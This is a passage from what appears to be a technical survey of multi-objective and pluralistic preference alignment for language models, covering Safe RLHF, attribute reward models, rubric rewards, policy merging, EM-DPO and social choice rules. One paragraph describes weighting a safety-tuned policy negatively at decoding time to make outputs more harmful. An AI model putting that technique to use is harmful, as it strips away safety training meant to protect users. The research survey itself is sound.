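On Meta's safety test, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it. On a tagged prompt, the helpfulness score doesn't affect the reward, so a refusal can beat a useful answer that is only slightly less safe. On other prompts, the rule can wrongly favour the less safe response. A response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, which beats the 0.05 given to a response with a safety score of 0.5 and a helpfulness score of 0.05.

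*Safe RLHF* treats safety as a limit that the policy must respect. Crowdworkers compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and also labelled each response safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. A reward model r learned from the helpfulness comparisons. A cost model c, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses, learned from the rest by minimising the average of

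−log σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · c(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · c(x, y₂)),

where y₁ is the more harmful response and s is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Comparisons alone could not fix this zero point, because they depend only on gaps.

Training then maximises E[r] subject to E[c] + d ≤ 0, where a larger d makes the limit stricter. The algorithm trains the policy on r − λc, raising λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowering it when the average is under.

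The researchers ran three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and collected new labels each time. The share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale, which turns pairwise wins into ratings.

For comparison, the researchers trained policies on r − νc with seven fixed values of ν between 0.01 and 100. According to GPT-4's judgements, extreme values improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. A different fixed weight might still work. If the policy could take any form, the best policy within the limit would also be the best for some fixed ν. Safe RLHF searches for that weight during training, so the developer doesn't have to guess it.

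The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can meet it and still give some very harmful responses. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 have an average cost of −0.1, which meets the limit when d is zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later variants that address this weakness. HC-RLHF requires the policy to meet the safety limit with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

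### Ratings of several attributes

Annotators can also rate each quality directly. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, asked about 1,000 people in the US to rate responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response. The reward model is a language model that turns the prompt and response into a vector z, followed by a linear layer with five outputs. Training minimises

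‖Wz − ratings‖²,

averaged over the data. Ratings have a fixed scale, so scores are comparable between prompts, and they also record how much better one response is than another.

A model built on Llama 3 70B and trained on this data chose the better response in 88.8% of RewardBench's main tests. The same underlying model scored 79.1% after training on Open Assistant's data and 73.9% after training on Anthropic's comparisons. The datasets differ in many ways besides their use of ratings, so the type of label may explain only part of the gap.

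The best prediction under a squared loss is the average rating, so if half the annotators rate a response 0 for helpfulness and half rate it 4, the model learns the same score as for a response everyone rates 2. HelpSteer2 filters out most such cases. It keeps the three ratings closest to each other, then drops pairs whose helpfulness ratings still differ by more than two points. Together with other quality checks, this excluded about half of all annotations.

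Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.791 in the final data. Agreement on coherence and complexity reached only 0.428 and 0.427, even after the filtering. People may therefore disagree about the scores as well as about how to weight them.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Safety should count for more when someone asks about explosives than when they ask about algebra. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced, therefore chooses the weights separately for each prompt. The researchers built it in three steps:

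1. They took an existing Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters, froze it, and fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.
2. They corrected for length, because most of the scores rose with verbosity. Each score became r_k′ = r_k − λ_k · r_verbose, with λ_k chosen so that r_k′ had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.
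3. They trained a small network, the gate, to read the prompt and output 19 non-negative weights g_k(x) that sum to one.

The final reward is Σ g_k(x) · r_k′(x, y). The gate learns from ordinary comparisons using the Bradley–Terry loss, while everything else stays fixed. The length correction is the same for every prompt, so it may also penalise a long answer to a question that needs one.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from. (The 90.8 in Dorka's comparison leaves out one of the benchmark's categories.) Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8%, and from reasoning, where it rose from 86.4% to 97.3%. ArmoRM also learned from eight datasets of ratings and ten of comparisons, so the gain may come from this data, from the design, or from both.

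A developer can look at the 19 scores and the weights to see why a response got a high reward. But the weights change with the prompt, so no single direction in the network's vectors represents the reward, according to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models.

The gate's only input is the prompt, so two people who ask the same question get the same weights. If it were trained on the votes in the three-response example, it would learn weights of about 0.6 for detail and 0.4 for caution and rank B first, just as a pooled reward does. ArmoRM therefore describes a single compromise in more detail. To serve different people, the gate would also need information about the user as input, like the router in MiCRo.

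### Written principles and rubrics

Language models can supply the labels for each quality. Williams had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare responses according to about a dozen written principles, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness, and trained a separate preference model for each. A logistic regression on human choices then gave each principle a weight. When the preference models were based on Llama-2-7B, crowdworkers preferred the resulting policy by a large margin to one trained on a single AI-labelled reward. Separate principles also seemed easier to learn, because preference models based on GPT-2-medium, which has about a twentieth of Llama's parameters, produced a policy as good as the one trained on a single reward from Llama.

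The regression gave a negative weight to avoiding sycophancy, so people had tended to choose the more sycophantic responses. A single reward model would have learned this tendency without anyone noticing. With separate scores, a developer can set that weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new labels. This makes predictions of the recorded choices slightly less accurate, but Williams suggests that it may bring the policy closer to what people really want.

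Research since 2025 has taken the idea further by writing new criteria for each prompt. A rubric for a medical question might ask whether the answer names the most likely cause and says when to see a doctor. A language model checks each criterion c_k, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward as

r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y),

where s is the score on one criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses equal weights, so its reward is the fraction of criteria that the response passes. Rubrics suit open-ended tasks, which have no single answer to check. The earlier work that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites includes *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) and applications to instruction following and to writing research reports.

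A small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on 81 validation prompts from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of responses that passed every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Responses became a third shorter, so the policy wasn't just writing more to cover more criteria. But the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose which version of the policy to keep, which probably makes the gain look larger than it is.

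Adding up points loses information. With equal weights, a medical answer whose only fault is not using plain language gets the same reward as one whose only fault is not mentioning an emergency. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, also point out that giving each criterion a fixed number of points doesn't reflect how well it separates the responses the policy currently produces. They borrow a model from educational testing, which estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Their method scored 1.7 points higher on average across four benchmarks than training on the summed rubric score. The method assumes that all the criteria indicate a single underlying quality, which would be a poor assumption for criteria that conflict.

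### Combining policies trained on single qualities

Training a new policy for every set of weights would be expensive. In theory, a developer needs only one policy per quality. Suppose π_k is the best policy for reward r_k, and all the policies share the same starting policy and the same β. The formula for the optimal policy gives

π_k(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_k(x, y)/β) / Z_k(x).

Raise each policy to the power of its weight w_k and multiply the results:

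Π π_k^(w_k) = π_ref^(Σ w_k) · exp(Σ w_k r_k/β) / Π Z_k^(w_k).

If the weights sum to one, the first factor is simply π_ref. The last factor doesn't depend on the response, so it disappears when we rescale the probabilities to sum to one. What remains is the optimal policy for the weighted reward r_w:

π_w(y | x) ∝ Π π_k(y | x)^(w_k).

In the three-response example with β = 0.5 and a starting policy that gives each response the same probability, the policy for detail produces A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. The policy for caution produces A 9% of the time, B 67% and C 24%. Combining the two policies with equal weights gives 31%, 51% and 19%, the same probabilities as training on the average of the two rewards. This match requires both policies to use the same β, because halving β for one would double the influence of its reward.

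Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, turned this formula into a method called multi-objective decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step the method picks the token with the highest weighted product of probabilities. This is an approximation, because the formula applies to whole responses. Two policies may both be likely to start with "Yes" but continue in completely different ways. The formula would then give most responses that start with "Yes" a low probability, but the method picks the first token using only the probabilities for that token.

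Multi-objective decoding achieved 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the policies' parameters in a test with Llama-2-7B and three rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Retraining on the weighted reward did better at balancing harmlessness with humour. Multi-objective decoding also has to run every policy for each token.

The same arithmetic can reverse a reward if one policy gets a negative weight. With weights of 5 for a policy trained to be helpful and −4 for one trained to be safe, responses became much more harmful, and the average harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88. Anyone who has both policies could therefore use the safe one to produce dangerous answers.

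Multi-objective decoding did less well in a later test in *Swiss-Knife* (2026). It had the highest safety score of any method, 0.992, but its quality score was only 0.348, compared with 0.800 for the paper's own system. Only two of multi-objective decoding's seven settings were on the Pareto front. With the paper's system, however, the weight a user requested for a quality had little clear relation to the responses' score on that quality.

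### Averaging the parameters

Rewarded soups avoid running several policies at once. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one pretrained network, fine-tune a copy on each reward, and average the copies' parameters:

θ = Σ w_k · θ_k.

Changing the weights then requires only averaging the parameters again, and the result takes no more compute to run than one policy. As with WARM's merged reward models, this works if the parameters stay close together. The averaged network's log-probabilities are then roughly the average of the copies' log-probabilities, so the network approximates the product of policies. Shi and colleagues point out that the two methods are identical if the policies differ only in a final linear layer.

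Rame and colleagues tested the method with LLaMA-7B on summaries, answers to programming questions, film reviews and a chat assistant. For news summaries, one reward measured completeness and the other factual accuracy. As the averaging weights varied, the averaged networks' scores formed a curve above the straight line between the two single-reward policies, so the compromises were better than a proportional trade-off.

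They also measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for the soups and 0.340 for policies retrained at each weight. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for the soups and 1.186 for the retrained policies. The soups came close to retraining, which needs a separate run for every trade-off. For the assistant, the reward models all measured whether an answer was adequate, so there was little real conflict between them.

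Shi and colleagues proved that averaging networks' weights, whatever the proportions, cannot always produce the best policy for a weighted reward. In one of their examples, reversing the sign of two particular matrices in a network's attention layer leaves its output unchanged, but averaging the altered network with the original sets both matrices to zero. Such mismatches are unlikely when the networks start from the same pretrained model, because their weights stay close together.

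Without pretraining, the method can fail badly. *LEMUR* (2026) trained policies for a simulated running robot on two different rewards, from the same starting values, and then averaged them. Every average did poorly, including the one halfway between the policies. The method has worked better with language models. In the *Swiss-Knife* test, five of the seven soups were on the Pareto front, more than for the paper's own system. But the soups were bunched together, so equal changes in the weights did not produce equal changes in behaviour.

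In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) averaged policies to serve users with opposing preferences. They defined the three pairs of preferences that the MaxMin-RLHF experiments also used, such as concise or informative. A user picks one preference from each pair, which gives eight possible combinations. They trained six policies, one per preference, and averaged the three that matched the user's picks. With ten pairs, 20 policies would cover 1,024 combinations.

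### One policy that takes the weights as input

A single policy can cover many trade-offs if it knows which one the user wants. Training draws random weights w for each prompt, gives them to the policy along with the prompt, and maximises

E[Σ w_k · r_k(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x, w) ‖ π_ref).

If the policy were flexible enough, it would learn the optimal π_w for every set of weights.

Jang and colleagues built such a policy to compare with their soups. It takes the weights as text, and each preference is either on or off. The training process was as follows:

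1. Tulu-30B, an open language model, answered 10,000 prompts under instructions that expressed the different preferences. GPT-4 compared the answers according to one preference at a time.
2. One reward model learned all six preferences. Its input included the preference, and its training data also contained neutral answers and answers that went against the preference.
3. For each training prompt, the researchers added one of the eight combinations as three written instructions. The smaller Tulu-7B wrote a response.
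4. The reward model scored the response three times, once for each instruction. The average of the three scores was the reward for reinforcement learning.

Using one reward model worked better than using six, which Jang and colleagues think is because separate models put their scores on different scales.

They compared six methods on 50 prompts with all eight combinations. A response won if the judge preferred it on more of the three qualities than its rival. The table shows each method's average win rate (%) against the other five, excluding ties.

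| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no instructions | 44.0 | 42.4 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| Original model, with instructions | 51.7 | 44.7 |
| Supervised training on preferred answers | 53.0 | 52.2 |
| One policy with weights as input | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| Personalized soups | 55.2 | 55.3 |

GPT-4 preferred the soups to the single policy in 53.0% of their direct comparisons, but people preferred them in only 43.8%. The single policy was trained on every combination, while the soups combined policies that were trained separately. The first two methods in the table received no information about the user, so beating them is not a demanding test.

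Later methods allow finer control. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two: Rewards-in-Context, which writes reward values into the prompt during supervised training, and Conditional Language Policy, which feeds the reward weights into the network's attention layers. The model in *HelpSteer* (2023), the predecessor of HelpSteer2, lets users adjust the verbosity and complexity of its answers.

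### Missing, overlapping and mismatched scores

Named scores, like a reward basis, miss any quality that none of them measures, such as the joke that distinguished response D from C. When Williams removed principles one at a time, predictions of people's choices became less accurate, and even perfect scores on the remaining principles would not have restored the lost accuracy.

Overlapping scores give users less control than the same number of distinct scores would. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943 and almost the same spread. If a user moves half the weight from helpfulness to correctness, the combined score still has a correlation of 0.986 with helpfulness alone, so the ranking hardly changes. Equal weights on all five attributes would also count the quality these two share nearly twice.

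The weights mean little unless the scores have comparable scales. Adding a constant to one score doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks responses, but multiplying that score by a constant can. If safety scores vary ten times as much as helpfulness scores, a reward with equal weights depends almost entirely on safety. Bradley–Terry scores have this problem, as they do in comparisons between groups, because more consistent choices produce larger gaps between scores.

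*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a method called GDPO that normalises each reward's advantage, a measure of how much better a response did than expected, before adding the advantages together. But normalising divides by the spread of the scores, so the gap between safety scores of 0.98 and 0.99 can count as much as the gap between a useless answer and an excellent one.

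### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

Suppose one response scores 1 for detail and 0 for caution, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 0.4 for both. None of them beats another on both qualities. If the weight on detail is w and the weight on caution is 1 − w, their weighted scores are w, 1 − w and 0.4. One of the first two scores is always at least 0.5, so the third response never wins, even for someone who wants a balance. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) makes the general point that training with fixed weights can't reach the parts of a Pareto front that curve inwards, and proposes changing the weights during training.

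Whether a front has such parts depends on which probabilities the policy can give to responses. A policy that produces each of the first two responses half the time averages 0.5 on both qualities, which beats the third response. If the policy can use any probabilities, any two policies can be mixed in this way, so the front of average scores never curves inwards. Every Pareto-optimal policy is then optimal for some set of weights. This remains true when closeness to the starting policy is another objective, because a mixture's KL divergence from that policy is at most the weighted average of its parts' divergences. But a real network may be unable to represent some mixtures, and then a weighted sum can miss a Pareto-optimal policy that the network could represent.

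A good average may also be the wrong goal. A user who gets reckless answers half the time and vague ones the other half never gets a balanced answer. A developer who wants every response to be balanced can rate each one by the lower of its two scores, which gives the third response 0.4 and the others zero.

Even when suitable weights exist, they may be hard to set. Without a KL penalty, the best policy in the three-response example switches from always producing B to always producing A as the weight on detail passes two thirds. A KL penalty makes the switch gradual. If A and B start out equally likely, the odds of A against B are exp((1.5w − 1)/β). With β = 0.1, raising w from 0.6 to 0.7 moves those odds from 0.37 to 1.65, so a small error in a person's weights can still change which answer they usually get.

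## Choosing a policy from several rewards: what the data allow

A developer with rewards for several groups can turn them into a policy in many ways, such as maximising the average reward, following the majority, or training a separate policy for each group. Some of these options depend on facts about the population that ordinary preference data doesn't contain.

### Different populations, identical votes

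An ensemble that is perfectly calibrated on pairwise votes can still be wrong about people's first choices, because populations with different rankings can produce the same votes. For example, if half the people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50 to 50. The same happens if half rank them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B, although B is then the first choice of half the people instead of none. If each person anonymously compares only one pair, collecting more data cannot distinguish the two populations.

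Two answers from each person can distinguish the two populations. If everyone compares A with B and B with C, the people who pick A over B will all pick B over C in the first population and C over B in the second.

Asking people for the best of three responses also works, and needs only one answer per person. First choices in the first population are split between A and C, and in the second between A and B. Together with pairwise votes from other people, these first choices determine the share of people with each of the six rankings. For example, anyone who prefers A to B but doesn't rank A first must rank the responses C, A, B, so the share of people with that ranking is the share who prefer A to B minus the share who rank A first.

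If choices are noisy, asking people to pick the best of three options can also show how strongly they feel. Suppose half the people value A, B and C at v, 0 and −v, the other half value them at −v, 0 and v, and everyone picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Votes between any two options then split evenly, whatever v is. But when people choose among all three, B's share is 1/(1 + e^v + e^(−v)), which is 33% if everyone is indifferent (v = 0), 24% if v = 1 and 5% if v = 3.

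An even split may also hide answers that a forced choice doesn't allow, such as "neither is better". *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether observed disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, from such hidden answers, or from both.

### When the whole population can be recovered

With more than a few responses, recovering the distribution of rewards across a population requires an assumption about how a person's rewards for different responses are related. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that a person's reward is θ · ψ(x, y), where ψ lists known features of the response and θ is the person's own vector of weights. They aim to recover the distribution of θ across the population. If half the people have weights θ and the other half −θ, people split evenly on every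 pair of responses whatever θ is, so one two-way choice per person is not enough to recover the distribution.

One choice from three options is enough, by a theorem that Jeremy Fox and co-workers proved in 2012 for models of consumer choice. The theorem assumes unlimited people who choose with Bradley–Terry noise, extended to several options. It also has three conditions:

- The features of the options must vary freely, at least within a small region around zero.
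- Very large weights must be rare enough that the distribution's moments (the averages of powers of the weights) determine it.
- The options a person sees must not depend on that person's tastes.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that two ordinary comparisons per person are also enough. They assume linear rewards too, but give every person's θ a length of one. They also assume that, for any direction q, the developer can find two responses whose features differ in that direction. A person then prefers the first response when θ · q is positive.

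Their argument starts with the population's average θ. If we draw q at random from all directions, and record q when a person prefers the first response and zero otherwise, the components perpendicular to that person's θ cancel out by symmetry. The average record is therefore c · θ, where c depends only on the number of features. Averaging over people gives c times the mean of θ, even if each person answers only one question. A developer needs only this mean to find the response with the highest average reward.

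One question per person isn't enough to measure how much people differ, as the θ and −θ example shows. With two random questions per person, we can record the matrix q₁q₂ᵀ if the person prefers the first response both times. Its average is c² times the average of θθᵀ, which gives the spread. More generally, one answer per person identifies the average of any function that changes sign when θ does. Two answers identify the average of any product of two such functions, and together these averages determine the whole distribution.

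A single graded answer, which shows whether the person's preference is stronger than some threshold, is also enough to identify the distribution for almost any threshold. The number of people needed to estimate a given moment of the distribution grows only polynomially with the number of features and the required precision. But a developer can't easily write responses that differ in any chosen direction, and real preferences may not be linear in the features.

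Chidambaram and colleagues say that the number of comparisons per person must grow with the number of features. This requirement applies to recovering each individual's θ. Recovering the distribution of θ takes fewer comparisons per person, because people with similar tastes answer different questions.

### EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues turn this theory into an algorithm called EM-DPO, which finds K types of annotator and trains a policy for each. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), so it needs no separate reward models. It repeats two steps:

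1. For each annotator i, compute the probability γ_ik of belonging to type k. This is proportional to w_k, the type's current share of the population, times the probability of all the annotator's choices under policy k's implied reward.
2. Set each w_k to the average of γ_ik over annotators. Then train every policy on all the data, multiplying the loss on annotator i's choices by γ_ik.

Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, EM-DPO splits an annotator between types when it is uncertain which type they belong to. It also accepts choices among three or more responses. A further step can combine the K policies into one by minimising the largest regret of any type.

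To test the theory, the researchers simulated three personalities choosing between phrases that described people. Two had exactly opposite tastes, and each simulated user answered one question. For the opposite personalities, the best policy predicted 58.4% of each one's choices after training on three-way questions, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% after training on two-way questions. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly lower with three-way questions (63.4%) than with two-way questions (65.1%). Policies trained with the true personality labels reached 71% to 77%. A three-way choice contains more information than a two-way choice, which may explain part of the gain.

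The other experiment simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who each answered 32 survey questions. EM-DPO was more accurate than a single DPO policy for Britain (by 2.9 points) and Pakistan (by 1.3), but less accurate for Indonesia (by 1.7) and Mexico (by 0.7). The combined policy lowered the largest regret from 3.18 to 1.73, although EM-DPO had apparently defined both the groups and the rewards used to measure that regret. Chidambaram and colleagues warn that the algorithm is sensitive to its starting values.

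### Learning the average reward

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that anonymous comparisons aren't enough to identify the response with the highest average reward. Ge and colleagues do recover the average from one comparison per person, but they give every θ the same length, which limits how much one person's preferences can outweigh another's. Shirali and colleagues don't make this assumption.

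Suppose 60% of choices favour A over B. With Bradley–Terry noise, this could happen if everyone values A 0.41 points above B, or if 68% of people value A 2 points above B and 32% value it 5.7 points below. A has the higher average reward in the first population, but B does in the second.

Knowing which two answers came from the same person helps somewhat. Let Δ be the gap between a person's rewards for two responses. DPO in effect treats the population's vote share E[σ(Δ)] as if it were σ(E[Δ]). Shirali and colleagues add a correction,

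E[σ(Δ)] ≈ σ(E[Δ]) + ½ σ″(E[Δ]) · Var(Δ).

To estimate the variance of Δ, they train a model to predict the probability that one person gives a particular pair of answers to two comparisons. They then use the same comparison for both, which lets them estimate the variance in choice probabilities between people. Dividing that variance by σ′(E[Δ])² gives the approximate variance of Δ.

If every type of user labels every pair, a version of DPO trained only on the pairs where all types agree can learn the policy for the average reward exactly. Since σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t, the odds that all types choose the first response rather than all choosing the second are exp(Σ Δ_u), where Δ_u is type u's reward for the first response minus its reward for the second. The unanimous pairs therefore follow a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is the sum over types.

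Using only the pairs on which all types agree wastes a lot of data. If ten types were each indifferent between two responses, they would all agree only once in 512 times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, a loss that depends on the responses only through the trained and starting policies must ignore every pair on which the types disagree if it is to find the right policy.

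Separate reward models avoid the problem. A developer can train one for each type of annotator on all of that type's labels, average the models' scores, relabel the comparisons with the average, and run ordinary DPO. This takes more training and storage, and requires knowing each annotator's type.

The researchers tested the unanimous-pairs method with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on pooled labels matched the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, while one trained on unanimous labels matched it on 93.9%. For DPO, using unanimous labels raised agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the researchers repeatedly sampled the types' choices on each pair until all three agreed, so the method used more labels than training on pooled labels did.

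### Five rules, five policies

Suppose the developer does know the groups' rewards. In the three-response example, without a KL penalty, five rules give five different policies. The table shows the average value each group gets under each one.

| Rule | Policy | Larger group (60%) | Smaller group (40%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Product of utilities | 20% A, 80% B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
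| Worst group | 33% A, 67% B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sampling by group size | 60% A, 40% B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Maximal lottery | A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The utilitarian rule maximises average utility, counting everyone's gains and losses equally. Shirali and colleagues defend it because comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to an arbitrary constant. They show that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages rank responses the same way whatever those constants are. Equal weights for people are then the natural choice, though Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

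Nash welfare, the product of utilities, weights each group by its size. If group k has size w_k and average value u_k, the rule maximises Σ w_k log u_k. An extra point therefore raises the sum more when it goes to a group with a low average value than to a group of the same size with a high one. In their survey of alignment and social choice, Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare is higher for the first response.

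If no value is negative, Nash welfare also guarantees each group a share of its highest possible value at least equal to the group's share of the population. A 40% group, for example, gets at least 40% of its highest possible value. This is because, at the best policy, shifting a little probability to group k's favourite response can't raise the total, which implies that u_k is at least w_k times the value of that favourite. Multiplying one group's values by a constant doesn't change the policy, but adding a constant does. If the smaller group's values were all 1 point higher, the mixture would become 80% A and 20% B.

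Sampling by group size gives each group control of the policy in proportion to its numbers. It needs only the group sizes and each group's own policy, and doesn't require comparing one group's gains with another's. But it can miss compromises, because it would never produce a response that both groups ranked a close second.

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses such that, on average, people prefer a response drawn from it to one drawn from any other distribution at least half the time. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea and Peter Fishburn developed it. Here the lottery always chooses A, since a majority prefers it to B and to C. When majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery divides the probability among several responses. For example, if a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, each response gets a probability of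 one third.

The maximal lottery and the pooled reward both need only vote shares, so anonymous comparisons are enough. In the example, the maximal lottery leaves the smaller group with nothing, however much that group dislikes A. The pooled reward's Borda ranking depends on which responses are in the data. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for 1,519 questions from Pew surveys in the US and found that a different mix of alternatives could change the ranking in 306 of them. Exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can.

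### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea of a maximal lottery to language models. (The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of a game, which is separate from Nash welfare.) Instead of a reward model, it uses a preference model P(y ≻ y′), which takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Training then looks for the policy

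max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. Because no one can list every possible response, the policy learns by playing against opponents built from its own earlier versions.

In practice each player also pays a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, the equilibrium in the three-response example is about 64% A, 31% B and 5% C. The pooled reward with the same β produces B more than 95% of the time. (The strength of the penalty isn't strictly comparable, because one method maximises a probability and the other a reward.)

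Nash learning can represent preference cycles and vote shares that no single reward can. However, it does not protect a minority that always loses, and it produces no per-group scores that the developer could inspect or reweight.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

A policy may come close to the highest possible average reward even if comparisons don't identify the response that achieves it. Social choice theorists measure the loss by distortion, which is the highest possible average reward divided by the policy's average reward, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. A distortion of 5 means that the policy might achieve only a fifth of the highest possible average reward.

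Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang calculated bounds for RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). As Halpern and colleagues summarise them, the bounds assume that:

- each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1;
- everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same noise, choosing y over z with probability σ(η(r(y) − r(z)));
- the prompt is fixed, the set of responses is finite, and the developer knows the exact vote shares.

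When η is large and each annotator makes one comparison, every rule has a distortion of at least about η/2 for some population. Nash learning matches this lower bound. The policy that maximizes the pooled reward without a KL penalty has a worst-case distortion of at least about η, and the proven upper bound grows as η².

A small example shows where the factor η/2 comes from. Let η = 10, and suppose 5% of people value y at 1 and z at 0, while the other 95% value y at 0 and z at 0.0106. The 5% nearly always choose y. The others are almost indifferent and choose z 53% of the time. As a result, z wins just over half the votes and a maximal lottery picks it, although y's average value is about η/2 = 5 times as high.

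The bound gets worse as people choose more consistently, because inconsistent choices are evidence of how strongly people prefer one response to another. Someone who sometimes picks the response they like less probably has a weak preference, but if they never do, their choices show only which response they prefer and not by how much.

Nash learning keeps its guarantee under a KL penalty, but only relative to the best policy that stays equally close to the starting policy. The bounds describe the worst population rather than a typical one. Under different assumptions, Ge and colleagues find the best average exactly.

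### Keeping several policies

The rules so far produce one policy for everybody. A developer who keeps the groups' policies separate can use them in three ways.

Showing a range of answers lets people choose for themselves. If the system offers both A and B, everyone in the three-response example gets their favourite, and the average value rises to 1, which no single policy can match. Ge and colleagues use the same idea to define the best set of responses, counting each person's value as that of their favourite in the set. Users can also see from the range that other people view the question differently.

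However, several answers take longer to read than one, and the developer must still decide which views to include. On a factual question, putting a false answer next to the true one may make both look reasonable.

Letting users steer means choosing the policy that matches the preferences they state or those inferred from their past choices. If the system always identified the user's group correctly, the average value would again be 1. If it identifies members of both groups correctly with probability p, the average is 0.3 + 0.7p, which beats always producing B when p is above 57%.

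The main objection to personalisation is that users may hear only views they already hold. Halpern and colleagues describe the risk of a narrower "information diet", which has led some researchers to call for limits. Shirali and colleagues add that a common policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Steering also can't help when the system knows nothing about the user.

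A policy that samples answers in proportion to how many people prefer them still gives minority answers some of the time, and it needs no information about the user. Fine-tuning tends to concentrate a policy on a few high-reward responses, and Halpern and colleagues argue that sampling from a mixture counteracts this over repeated use, particularly in creative work. Proportional sampling would also suit a developer who wants simulated survey answers to vary as real ones do.

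Sampling often serves individual users poorly. In the three-response example, people get their own group's favourite only 52% of the time. The same question can also produce conflicting answers on different days. If 5% of the weight belongs to a policy that gives dangerous medical advice, one answer in 20 comes from it. Matching the population's choices also doesn't make the mixture a guide to what people value. Shirali and colleagues think trained policies shouldn't stand in for a population's collective preferences at all.

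### Why annotators might misreport

Any rule that combines people's preferences can give them a reason to misstate their own. In the three-response example, the pooled reward ranks B first, but members of the larger group prefer A. If they claim to prefer C to B, B's score falls, and A wins once slightly more than a third of the group does this. The larger group's value then rises from 0.5 to 1, while the smaller group's falls from 1 to 0.

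Users whose ratings feed back into training might care which response wins, and so might a company or political movement that can organise many accounts, while a contractor paid by the hour may not. Methods that infer groups could also be manipulated, since a few people who pretend to have an unusual taste might create a new group.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes a measure from auction research called regret, which is the most an agent could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same. This differs from a group's regret about the policy it gets. Designers can estimate an agent's regret by searching for profitable lies, and they can train a mechanism to reduce it. But a weak search misses some of these lies, so a mechanism can look less vulnerable to misreporting than it is.

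The incentive to lie is hard to remove completely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s shows that if a deterministic rule can select any of three or more options and allows any ranking of them, someone can sometimes gain by lying unless the rule always follows one person. The theorem does not apply to a rule that draws one person at random and follows their preferences. Under that rule, a lie matters only if the liar is drawn, and the liar would then get something other than their favourite. In the three-response example, the random rule's average value is 0.06 points lower than the utilitarian rule's.

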